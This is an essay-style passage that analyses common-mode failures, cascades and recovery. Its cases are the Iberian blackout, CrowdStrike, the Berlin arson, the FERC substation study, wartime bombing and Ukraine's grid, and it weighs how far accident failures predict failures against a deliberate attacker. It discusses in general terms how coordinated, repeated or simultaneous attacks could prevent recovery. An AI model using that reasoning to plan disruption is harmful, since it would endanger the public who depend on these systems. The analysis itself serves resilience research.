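Divided decision-making makes a measure less likely to succeed when every government must act, but more likely when one is enough. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 90 per cent chance of acting in time. A measure that needs all ten has a 35 per cent chance of success, while one that needs any single government is almost certain to succeed. If all ten copy one adviser, both chances become 90 per cent.

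The protection depends on the governments deciding for themselves, and often they do not. The UK has four governments with their own powers over health, yet all four locked down on 23 March. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports the inquiry's finding that lockdowns became inevitable because of "the acts and omissions of the four governments". Four governments that rely on much the same scientific advice are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which supposedly independent parts fail together from one shared cause.

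Local decisions can also be better timed. According to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a modelling study of the UK, a single national date for restrictions can be too early in some places and too late in others. Places that follow different policies also let others see what works, though only if someone is watching and willing to change policy. During the pandemic, some European countries took in hospital patients from overwhelmed neighbours. This was possible because the virus had not hit them all equally hard at the same time. An adversary might be able to prevent such help by timing its attack to hit every country at once.

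### Preparedness in 2026

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement to improve how countries prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. It is not yet in force because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. In May 2026 they asked for up to another year to negotiate the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

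The countries' interests conflict, so better administration alone would not resolve the disagreement. Poorer countries fear handing over samples and genetic data quickly with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would make it very hard to hold a company to any promise to share. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the current target as May 2027, more than seven years after the emergency declaration. The United States is not part of the negotiations, because President Trump ordered it in January 2025 to leave the WHO and stop work on the agreement.

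Progress inside countries is harder to measure. Jang and colleagues, writing in July 2026, had to use preparedness scores from 2021, which don't reflect five years of new investment, budget cuts and staff departures. The CDC has made some changes that directly address its failure in 2020. In 2022 it completed its general emergency framework and added guidance on managing laboratories during an emergency. But in a May 2026 copy of federal audit records, the HHS Office of Inspector General's recommendation that the CDC write policies and procedures for developing test kits is still open. This may mean only that the paperwork is unfinished, or it may mean that the next small laboratory given an urgent job will have to work out its procedures as it goes.

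## How failures spread through power, transport and software

The CDC's faulty test kit was what engineers call a *single point of failure*, a part that a whole system depends on. They usually guard against this with *redundancy*, which is spare or duplicate capacity that takes over when a part fails.

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the system it backs up. Suppose either of two cables can supply a town, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both that week is one in 10,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a flood that destroys both, the total risk is about eleven times as high. The flood would cause a common-mode failure, as would a saboteur who attacked both cables on the same night. In October 2022 somebody cut two fibre-optic cables in Germany, one near Berlin and the other hundreds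 of kilometres away near Herne. The railway's radio network relied on each as a backup for the other, and trains across northern Germany stopped for about three hours.

A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one part of a system to the parts that depend on it. It can bring down a system that has no single point of failure, as happened to the power grid in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

### The Iberian blackout

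At 12.33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. More than 50 million people were without electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spain's government ruled out a cyberattack, as Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports. Digital Substation notes that grid operators' calculations that morning had shown the system was "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any one component.

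The problem was high voltage. Alternating-current grids carry *reactive power*, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. Lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, and generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power. The table follows the final investigation by a panel of 49 experts, as summarised by Power Magazine and in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity grid operators.

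| Spanish time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12.03 to 12.22 | Power and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raised the voltage. |
| From 12.32.00 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and so absorbed less reactive power. The voltage climbed. |
| 12.32.57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. |
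| 12.33.16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 megawatts. |
| 12.33.17 | Plants in five provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 megawatts. |
| 12.33.19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12.33.21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected. |
| 12.33.24 | The last link to France stopped, and the Iberian grid collapsed. |

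The plants disconnected because they had protection against high voltage, which can damage equipment. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for every plant still running. Some owners had set their protection to act below the required voltage, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

Spain's rules also left very little margin between the voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. The main grid could reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Suppose every plant disconnects above 440 kilovolts and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3. If the grid is at 420, it can lose six plants and reach only 438, so no more disconnect. If it is already at 438, losing one plant raises it to 441 and the rest disconnect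 too.

The emergency systems in both countries were designed to cut off some customers automatically when there is too little generation. They worked as designed, but cutting off customers could not bring the voltage down, and may have raised it by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. The protection on the lines to France was more useful because it separated the two grids "automatically, promptly and safely", according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, and the rest of Europe kept its power apart from a small area near the border.

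Spain could have defended itself better with equipment it already had. Only about 58 per cent of the capacity of its shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, was in use at 12.32. Minutes earlier, staff had disconnected some of the reactors when the swings briefly lowered the voltage. They switched the reactors by hand and did not have time to reconnect them. Many wind and solar plants could also control voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the Spanish grid operator had identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. It had sent the regulator a draft in July 2021, almost four years before the blackout.

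The panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power control could have prevented the cascade, so the collapse is good evidence of a defence shortfall. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could cause the same collapse on purpose, because the grid became fragile through an unusual combination of events, including the operators' response to the swings. An attacker would have had to create those conditions or recognise them in time.

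Engineers began restoring power within minutes. France re-energised a line into Spain at 12.44, and Morocco's connection followed at 13.04, according to the timeline in ENTSO-E (2025). Hydroelectric plants in Spain attempted a *black start*, starting without power from the grid. Several regional attempts failed, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal's two black-start plants also failed at first, and succeeded only at 16.11 and 17.26. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00.22 and Spain's at about 04.00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 07.00.

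### One faulty file

CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a common-mode failure on 19 July 2024 when it sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The company's software looks for signs of intruders, and it needs frequent updates to recognise new ones. A flaw in the program that checked these updates let the bad file through, as TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* describes.

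The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024) quotes a Microsoft vice president, David Weston, who attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's popularity with "enterprises that run many critical services". The update could hit an airline and a hospital that had no connection to each other, because both had bought the same product. In Spain, by contrast, the failure of one power plant raised the voltage for the next.

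Shared software can make many organisations as easy to attack as one. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each of 20 companies. If the attempts are independent, the chance of breaking into all 20 is close to zero. If all 20 automatically install updates from one supplier that is equally hard to break into, the chance of reaching all of them is 5 per cent. The SolarWinds spies reached their victims through a supplier's updates. A large supplier probably has better defences than most of its customers, but it is also worth much more effort to attack.

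The CrowdStrike failure had a very large effect but gave nobody control of the affected computers, because an attacker can't use a crashed computer either. An intruder who wanted to keep using the machines would have had to leave them running, as the SolarWinds spies did.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but machines that had already crashed stayed down, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows installations online was back to more than 97 per cent of the level before the update by 24 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they do not show what share of the 8.5 million affected machines had recovered. A deliberate attack would probably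 take longer to undo, because the attacker would not withdraw the file or explain what was wrong with it.

Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. An organisation can therefore protect itself by running a mixture of systems, but it then has more products to maintain, each with its own flaws. Doing without security software is also risky, because such software stopped the destruction at the large Polish heat plant.

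### Two attacks on equipment

In April 2013 attackers shot at the Metcalf electrical substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers, which raise or lower voltage between parts of the grid. Operators avoided a local blackout by routing power around the site, and nobody had been arrested eleven months later, according to WGBH's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014). The attack showed that the substation was poorly protected, but also that the grid could keep running without it.

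Berlin had less spare capacity where it was needed. Early on 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a cable bridge in the south-west of the city. About 45,400 households lost power, according to records of the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament. The blackout also hit 2,200 businesses and left around 100,000 people without electricity or heating in cold weather. Hundreds of patients were in the affected area, but their hospitals and homes had emergency power.

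The fire damaged cables that would take "a very long time to repair", according to *After this fire* (2026) by Stromnetz Berlin, which runs the city's grid. The company therefore built a temporary connection. It restored power to about 22,000 households by the evening of 4 January, mostly by other routes, and to nearly everyone by 2.10 pm on 7 January. This was a day earlier than the company first expected, but the power cut was still Berlin's longest since 1945.

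The arson also suggests that a warning does not always lead to enough protection. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin records that an earlier attack in the district of Johannisthal, in September 2025, had led Stromnetz Berlin to analyse its risks and introduce new security measures. No one could reasonably expect guards on every cable in the city four months later, but a bridge that carried the supply for 45,000 households was an obvious place to look for a common-mode failure.

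### The nine-substation claim

Losing nine substations to physical attacks could black out the United States, according to an unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate electricity grid. The Wall Street Journal reported the study in March 2014.

FERC used software to model how losing important substations would affect the grid. The study covered 30 critical substations and found that different sets of nine gave similar results, according to Student News Daily's partial reprint of the Journal's article. Time's *U.S. Could Be Plunged Into Blackout by Minimal Attacks* explains that the study assumed a hot summer day with the grid running close to capacity. The blackout could then last for weeks or months.

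FERC refused to release or discuss the analysis, so outsiders cannot check how it modelled the operators' response or how often the result depended on the hot day. Some federal officials, including David Ortiz, then a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Energy, thought the analysis might overstate the danger. The public reports do not give their reasons in enough detail to establish whether they were right.

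A memo quoted in Utility Dive claimed that if attackers destroyed nine substations "and a transformer manufacturer", the whole American grid would be down for at least 18 months. A model of how a blackout spreads cannot establish that figure, because it depends on repairs. Nearly all of the country's roughly 55,000 substations would be undamaged. Operators could presumably restart parts of the grid without the missing nine, much as the Spanish restored power region by region, although they might have to ration power for a long time. Eighteen months is much more believable as an estimate of how long full repairs would take than as the length of a national blackout.

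The underlying worry is still reasonable. An attacker who picked nine of the 55,000 substations at random would have only about a one in 200 chance of hitting even one of the critical 30, whereas an attacker with the list could hit nine of them. Because so few substations are critical, defenders do not need to guard them all. Security Magazine's *FERC Rejects Security Proposal from Utilities Group* reports that proposed security rules might have covered only a few hundred substations, which could be a sensible use of a limited budget if the rules covered the right ones.

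### A campaign against several sectors

*Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (2024), a study by the think tank RAND for the office that oversees America's intelligence agencies, describes a hypothetical campaign against the United States in several phases. It groups infrastructure into seven classes and examines how an attack on one could disrupt the others. The attacker wants to limit the government's choices, disrupt military deployment and cause hardship for civilians.

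The Iberian blackout is a real example of these dependencies. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) reports that trains, traffic lights, cash machines, phones and internet access all failed. The loss of voice communications at local distribution companies and power plants then slowed engineers' work to restore power. The expert panel recommended that these companies and plants have at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on the public network.

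How far a power cut spreads to other sectors depends on how long their backups last. A hospital with three days of fuel could get through the Iberian blackout without help, but would run out more than a day before the end of the Berlin one. It would then need a delivery, which would require working roads and fuel depots. Berlin's government asked the German army to carry fuel for emergency generators. An attacker who hit the power supply and fuel distribution together could make such deliveries much harder to arrange, which is the main reason to take a coordinated campaign more seriously than a series of separate attacks.

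RAND's researchers based their case on reports of recent attacks, so the individual dependencies are real, but the campaign that joins them is hypothetical. The exercise can show that damage in one sector might multiply damage in another, but not how often an attacker could get every phase to work or whether repair crews would recover between phases. The imagined attacker also aims only to delay troops, which is much easier than taking over a country. A week's delay could decide the opening of a war, even if every power station was running again the week after.

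### Wide failures and lasting ones

The failures that affected the most people did not last the longest. The blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 500 times as many people as the one in Berlin, but it was much shorter.

| Event | Extent | Duration | Main task in restoring service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout | More than 50 million people | Up to about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain | Restarting the grid |
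| CrowdStrike update | About 8.5 million machines | Hours for many, days for others | Repairing software, often by hand |
| German railway cables | Trains across northern Germany | About three hours | Restoring radio communications |
| Metcalf shooting | 17 transformers | No blackout | Sending power around the substation |
| Berlin arson | About 45,400 households | Up to four days and eight hours | Building a temporary connection |
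| Nine-substation model | The whole United States | Weeks or months, or over 18 months in the memo | Replacing large transformers |

The type of damage explains much of the difference. Spain's power plants disconnected before high voltage could do them much harm, so engineers mainly had to restart equipment rather than replace it. The protections that spread the blackout therefore probably also shortened it. In Berlin, the fire destroyed only a small amount of equipment, but even a temporary replacement took days.

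Large transformers would usually take much longer to replace. Manufacturers build most of them to order, each can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and a new one commonly takes more than a year to arrive. Grid companies keep some spares, so repair times can rise sharply once losses exceed the spares. If a country has 20 suitable spares, it can replace 15 lost transformers about as fast as crews can move and install them. If it loses 60, the last 40 have to come from factories, or engineers have to find a way to run the grid without them.

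## How societies recover from large shocks

*Resilience* is the ability to restore function after damage by repair, substitution or improvisation, as when engineers run a damaged grid without its missing transformers. It differs from *redundancy*, which means having spares, and from *robustness*, which means not breaking in the first place. Germany showed all three under Allied bombing in the Second World War. Its submarine pens were robust because bombs could not get through their 12-foot concrete roofs. Its aircraft industry had redundancy because it had more factory capacity than it used. Its largest synthetic oil plant was resilient because several thousand workers got it partly running again about ten days after a raid stopped production.

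These examples come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which the American government set up to find out what the bombing had achieved. Its staff inspected several hundred factories, cities and other sites, collected German records and questioned thousands of people, including nearly all the surviving German leaders. The survey had little reason to play down the bombers' success, so its evidence that German factories kept recovering is fairly convincing.

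### German industry under repeated attack

Allied planners targeted ball bearings because German war production depended on them, and about half the output came from around one town, Schweinfurt. A raid in August 1943 cut September production there to 35 per cent of its earlier level. The attackers lost 62 of their 228 bombers in a second raid in October and did not return for four months. The Germans used the time to spread production over more sites, redesign equipment to take other kinds of bearing, and draw on their stocks. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

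From late February 1944, bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany. Yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January, and 39,807 in the whole of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. Spare capacity explains much of this. Many factories worked only one shift, so managers could replace wrecked machines with idle ones, and machine tools often survived when the building around them did not. A company that holds two days of stock and runs its machines all night would have much less in reserve.

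Oil was different because the bombers kept returning. The table follows Leuna, the largest of the synthetic oil plants.

| Attacks in 1944 | Production resumed | Level reached before the next heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | About ten days later | Partial production |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75 per cent of capacity |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53 per cent |
| 20 July | About 23 July | 35 per cent |
| Seven attacks from 28 July to 7 October | 14 October | 28 per cent |

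Crews restarted the Leuna plant within two or three days of each attack in July, but output reached a lower level each time. Over the whole campaign, 22 attacks held Leuna to an average of 9 per cent of capacity. Production of aviation fuel at Germany's synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September, although the official in charge had as many as 350,000 men for repairs and new construction.

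A repaired plant is useful only until the next attack. If repairs take ten days, a plant attacked every 30 days works two-thirds of the time, and one attacked every ten days never works. The Survey concluded that no single attack permanently knocked out an indispensable industry, and that "persistent re-attack was necessary".

The Allies also missed a serious weakness in the German power grid. The grid was so short of capacity that German officials discussed their fear of the Allies finding out, and destroying 95 power stations would have removed over half of the country's generating capacity. The Allies left the grid alone, partly because they believed that Germany could easily switch electricity from one region to another. Even a well-resourced attacker with years to study an enemy may overlook a gap in that enemy's defences.

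By early 1945 the bombing of oil plants and railways had brought the German economy close to collapse. The Survey thought the army could not have kept fighting effectively for more than a few months. But the Allies took control of Germany by sending in their armies.

### Bombed cities and districts decades later

Economists have used wartime bombing to study recovery over much longer periods. Davis and Weinstein (2002) asked in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* whether the bombing of Japan permanently changed the relative sizes of 303 Japanese cities. American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities they targeted and left 40 per cent of the residents homeless.

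Davis and Weinstein estimated how much the destruction had reduced each city's growth from 1940 to 1947, then looked at whether the worst-hit cities grew faster afterwards. On their scale, 0 would mean that the loss was permanent and −1 that the city had fully made it up. The result for 1960 was −1.05. After adjusting for each city's growth rate before the war, it was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965, so a full recovery took a little under 20 years. Government reconstruction money seems to have made little difference. Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier growth trend, though it took somewhat longer than most. In a later study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically regained even the same industries it had before.

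These results describe each city's share of the population. If every Japanese city had lost a third of its people, the shares would have stayed the same and the method would have shown no damage. In fact, about 80 per cent of the cities in the sample, with 37 per cent of the urban population, were virtually untouched.

Vietnam was much poorer than Japan, and American aircraft dropped at least three times as great a weight of bombs on Indochina as they had in the whole of the Second World War. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts. Simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could mislead, because the armed forces may have bombed places that were already poor. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border, where the bombing was heaviest. Foreign negotiators had set the border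 in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with nearby districts' prospects.

Miguel and Roland estimate that an average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised a Vietnamese district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, when the average rate was 41 per cent. The plausible range runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5, so there may have been no lasting effect. Heavily bombed provinces may have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but consumption there then grew faster, and extra state investment probably helped them catch up. Miguel and Roland later corrected the mapped locations of some districts and updated their results, so the exact figures in the original paper warrant some caution.

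The researchers who compared Vietnamese districts say their method cannot measure the war's effect on the country as a whole. Income per head in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand. The war could account for a good part of that difference without showing up in a comparison between districts, though there are many other reasons for it.

Other places did worse. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) finds that American bombing hindered economic growth in Laos, which is still one of the world's poorest countries. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that bombed cities in West Germany regained their populations much as Japanese cities had, but those in East Germany did not follow the same pattern. Recovery probably depends heavily on the government and economy in place after the shock.

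The timing of these recoveries matters as much to the low-bar argument as their strength. Japan and West Germany rebuilt after they surrendered, under occupation by the countries that had bombed them. A rebuilt city therefore doesn't show that its people kept or regained control. Conquerors may even want the recovery, because they can use working institutions.

### Cooperation and panic

All of these recoveries needed people who would turn up and work. Sociologists who have studied disasters mostly report that crowds do not panic. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped to found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, concluded from decades of fieldwork that panic is rare and that survivors do much of the early rescue work themselves. In the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, more than 99 per cent of the people below the floors that the aircraft hit got out, according to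 the official American investigation, and most of them walked down the stairs in good order.

Shipwrecks are one exception. In a 2012 study of 18 wrecks, the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson found that crew survived more often than passengers, and men more often than women, which suggests that many people put themselves first. Looting was also widespread on the island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, which Quarantelli himself studied. Officials can react badly too. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, exaggerated reports of violence contributed to the New Orleans mayor's decision to move police from rescue work to stopping looters.

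Cooperation usually survived bombing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that German morale fell under the raids, but most people kept working as long as they had anything to work with. The Survey credits this partly to the power of a police state, so the finding is weak evidence that people will cooperate freely under bombing.

Most disaster research covers short, local events in which help soon arrives from elsewhere. It offers less guidance on how people would behave after a year of shortages, or if an enemy were sending them false instructions.

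### Ukraine's power grid

Ukraine is the best modern test of how a society recovers while an enemy keeps attacking. Russia began large-scale strikes on the country's power system in October 2022. Strikes on 23 November cut off power to much of the country and disconnected all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control from the grid. Engineers reconnected the plants within about two days.

In the first winter, the strikes on Ukraine's power system mainly hit high-voltage substations. They later shifted to thermal and hydroelectric power plants, which take longer and cost more to restore, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine*. Unlike a storm or a virus, which has no aim, the attacker adapted to the defender's strengths.

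The table gives estimates of Ukraine's working generating capacity. The figure for 2021 and the two for winter 2025–26 come mainly from *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*, and those for 2024 from *Ukraine’s energy security*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Demand can reach about 18 gigawatts (GW) in cold weather.

| Time | Working capacity |
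|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 GW |
| Mid-2024, after concentrated attacks | 12 GW |
| Before winter 2024–25 | About 15 GW |
| Before winter 2025–26 | 17.6 GW |
| After strikes in winter 2025–26 | Less than 10 GW |

Green Deal Ukraina's *Lessons from last winter* puts the last figure at 10.5 to 12 GW. The figures probably cover different sets of plants. Glavred's *Не лише блекаути* ("Not Only Blackouts"), for example, gives the grid operator's figure for capacity available before winter 2026–27 as 57 per cent of the February 2022 level, which looks better than the table suggests.

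Ukraine lost some of its generating capacity when Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Missiles and drones have since damaged many other power stations.

Ukraine has repaired its power system quickly, but not quickly enough to keep up with Russian attacks. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported in early March that Russia had damaged more than 9 GW of capacity since October and that crews had partly restored 3.5 GW. On average, roughly 1.8 GW was damaged and 0.7 GW partly restored each month. In a better month around the new year, repairs exceeded new damage by about 1.4 GW, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Winter outlook 2025/2026* (2026).

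OSW, a Polish research institute, judges in *Racing against the next winter* (2026) that Russia significantly weakened Ukraine's power system but again failed to paralyse it. People in Kyiv and other large cities went through long power cuts, and some districts lost heating. Petrol and diesel supplies held up because they came from many places.

Foreign help was a large part of this. Ukraine joined its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion began. In January 2026 it was importing up to 1.9 GW, according to the Embassy of Ukraine's *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026). That is only about a tenth of peak demand, but it added nearly a fifth to what the country's own plants could then produce. The embassy also said that energy companies had no transformers or other critical equipment left in reserve. It was asking for donations and so had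 a reason to stress the need, but if it was right, further repairs depended on what other countries could send.

The attacks continued into the next winter. UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the energy company DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions. The total presumably counts many homes more than once because they lost power repeatedly. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW* describes a forecast by the think tank DiXi Group of how large the shortage could get by the end of March 2027. With moderate weather and no major new damage, supply would fall short in 8 per cent of hours, by up to 2.57 GW. Heavier attacks would raise this to 68 per cent of hours and 5.67 GW. A long cold spell would add only another 1 GW, so the forecast shortage depends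 more on further attacks than on the weather.

All this does not prove that a society can withstand any attacker. Russia had limited means, and the analysts quoted by Glavred say its aims include driving people out of cities, weakening the economy and gaining leverage in negotiations. An attacker can pursue these aims without destroying everything it could. Ukraine's three remaining nuclear plants provide half of its capacity, and Russia is not known to have tried to destroy their reactors. An attacker that didn't care about radiation, or about how other countries reacted, might have tried to destroy them.

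### Kyivstar, Maersk and luck

Engineers can repair some damage from computer attacks without replacing much equipment. On 12 December 2023, attackers brought down the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, which had about 24 million customers. Some air-raid warning systems stopped working. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the attackers had been inside the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Kyivstar began restoring calls the next day and had restored all its main services by 20 December.

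The attackers had access for at least seven months, and the disruption they caused lasted about eight days. The company still had its masts, its cables and engineers who knew the network, and many customers could get a SIM card from a rival. Recovery would have been much harder if the same attack had stopped every phone company, because engineers need to talk to each other to make repairs.

The shipping company Maersk also recovered quickly, but partly by luck. In June 2017 destructive software called NotPetya spread through the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. The United States and Britain later blamed Russia's military for the attack. Maersk was not the intended target, but a computer in its Ukrainian office had the accounting program installed, and the company lost most of its network within hours.

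Maersk had about 150 servers that stored the directory of its users and what each could do. They copied their data to one another, so any one could replace any other. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Staff flew the surviving server's data to Britain and rebuilt the network from it. Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while employees handled about 80 per cent of the usual volume by hand.

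Maersk's 150 copies of the directory protected it well against separate breakdowns, but hardly at all against a single failure that could disable them all at once. Maersk could probably have rebuilt the directory without the server in Ghana, but nobody knows how much longer that would have taken.

Maersk's luck in having a server offline during the NotPetya attack may be less extraordinary than it looks. If each of 150 servers is offline 1 per cent of the time, and the outages are independent, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one is offline at any moment. The chance falls to 14 per cent if each is offline only 0.1 per cent of the time. Large, untidy organisations may often have a forgotten laptop or a disconnected office that survives an attack. But NotPetya struck once, with no follow-up against the machines it had missed. A deliberate attacker could wait for the server to come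 back online, or attack again as soon as Maersk connected the rebuilt network.

### Societies that did not recover

Germany, Japan, Vietnam and Ukraine all kept many people who knew how to run things. They also all left good records, which makes them a biased sample. For example, 60 of 100 societies might recover from terrible shocks. If all 60 leave good records but only ten of the 40 failures do, a historian will find 60 recoveries among 70 cases, an apparent recovery rate of 86 per cent instead of 60.

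Around 1200 BC, palaces fell across Greece and the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up. The Greeks then stopped writing for roughly four centuries, so we know much less about life in the aftermath. The archaeologist Eric Cline argues in *1177 B.C.* (2014) that the region's states were so dependent on one another that several shocks together brought down the system. His sequel, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), gives more attention to the survivors. Egypt and Assyria carried on, although weakened, and the Phoenicians flourished.

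Historians disagree about how often societies collapse. Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) defines collapse as a rapid loss of social complexity. He argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and infrastructure, that each addition brings less benefit than the last, and that a society can eventually become too stretched to absorb another shock. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, objects that many famous collapses were really changes of government or movements of people. Maya cities emptied, for example, but millions of Maya are alive today.

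The two sides are partly measuring different things, because a people can survive while its institutions and skills do not. Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that when Roman rule ended in Britain, even basic industries such as wheel-made pottery disappeared and the economy sank below its pre-Roman level. Britain eventually recovered, but a recovery that takes centuries would not help people who had to stop an attacker from strengthening its control. A society that lost its engineers might also be unable to win back control from an enemy that still had factories and computers.

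### If every region were hit at once

In nearly all the well-documented recoveries, help came from places the shock had missed. Most Japanese cities had hardly any bomb damage in the Second World War. About 70 per cent of the bombs and other munitions the United States used in Vietnam fell on 10 per cent of the districts, and the state could invest more in the places that were wrecked. Ukraine gets support from Europe's grid and factories.

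Losing that help can make recovery much slower. Suppose a country has ten equal regions with 100 repair crews in each, and an attack on a region causes 5,000 days of work for one crew. If the attack hits one region and the others each send half their crews, 550 crews can finish the work in about nine days. If it hits all ten, each region has only its own crews and needs 50 days. The wait for equipment could be much longer. If the world's factories could make 1,000 large transformers a year and attackers destroyed 4,000, some countries would wait four years even if the factories were undamaged.

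The Black Death spread across almost all of Europe between 1347 and 1352 and killed perhaps a third to a half of its people. Populations took generations to recover, yet the main kingdoms survived, and courts and tax collectors were soon at work again. This is impressive evidence of resilience, since hardly any region could help another. But the plague left fields, tools and books intact, and most people already grew their own food or lived near those who did, whereas a modern city depends on electricity, fuel and deliveries from far away.

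It would also be much harder for an attacker to hit everywhere than to hit somewhere. The Allies had to bomb Leuna repeatedly, flying 6,552 bomber missions against that target alone. Software attacks such as NotPetya spread much more easily, but they usually leave the equipment in place, and repair crews learn from each one. To prevent recovery everywhere, an attacker would have to do damage that takes a long time to repair, or repeat its attacks faster than people could repair the damage, and keep this up in every region that might help another.

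## Whether failures against accidents predict failures against enemies

Pandemics and blackouts support the low-bar argument only if institutions that fail against a virus or a voltage surge would also fail against an intelligent enemy. The simplest reason to think they would is that an enemy who could cause any of the things that might go wrong by chance would pick the worst. In the example of three sites and one guard, a well-chosen strike against the best defence did almost twice as much damage as a random one.

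Failure against an accident predicts failure against an enemy only where the enemy could do comparable damage with the means it has, before anyone stops it. No attacker can cause everything that chance can. For example, a city may cope badly with an earthquake, but no enemy can shake every building in it.

Some systems handle accidents very well and attacks very badly. People who infer from an institution's good record against accidents that it is fairly safe from attack are therefore making a worse mistake than those who make the opposite inference.

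### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Engineers usually design for a machine that suffers random errors, which the security writer Schneier calls Murphy's computer in *Security Engineering*. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a harder problem, in which an opponent controls the machine and makes it give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

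Anderson and Needham's examples are cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of coded messages that computers use to establish who is at the other end. Most involve only two to five messages, so they ought to be easy to get right. Yet nobody noticed a serious flaw in one protocol for 12 years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for 17. Ordinary use would not have exposed either flaw, because each mattered only when somebody misused the messages on purpose. Anderson and Needham compare exploiting the second flaw to a trick in postal chess, in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once, one as White and one as Black, and passes each one's moves to the other. Both grandmasters play properly, and neither has any reason to suspect a problem.

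The same paper also offers some support for the idea that carelessness about accidents goes with carelessness about enemies. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and electricity meters in which the great majority of security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management. Defenders should plan for Satan's computer, but many real attackers have needed only the mistakes that a badly run organisation makes anyway.

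### Defending against dice and against enemies

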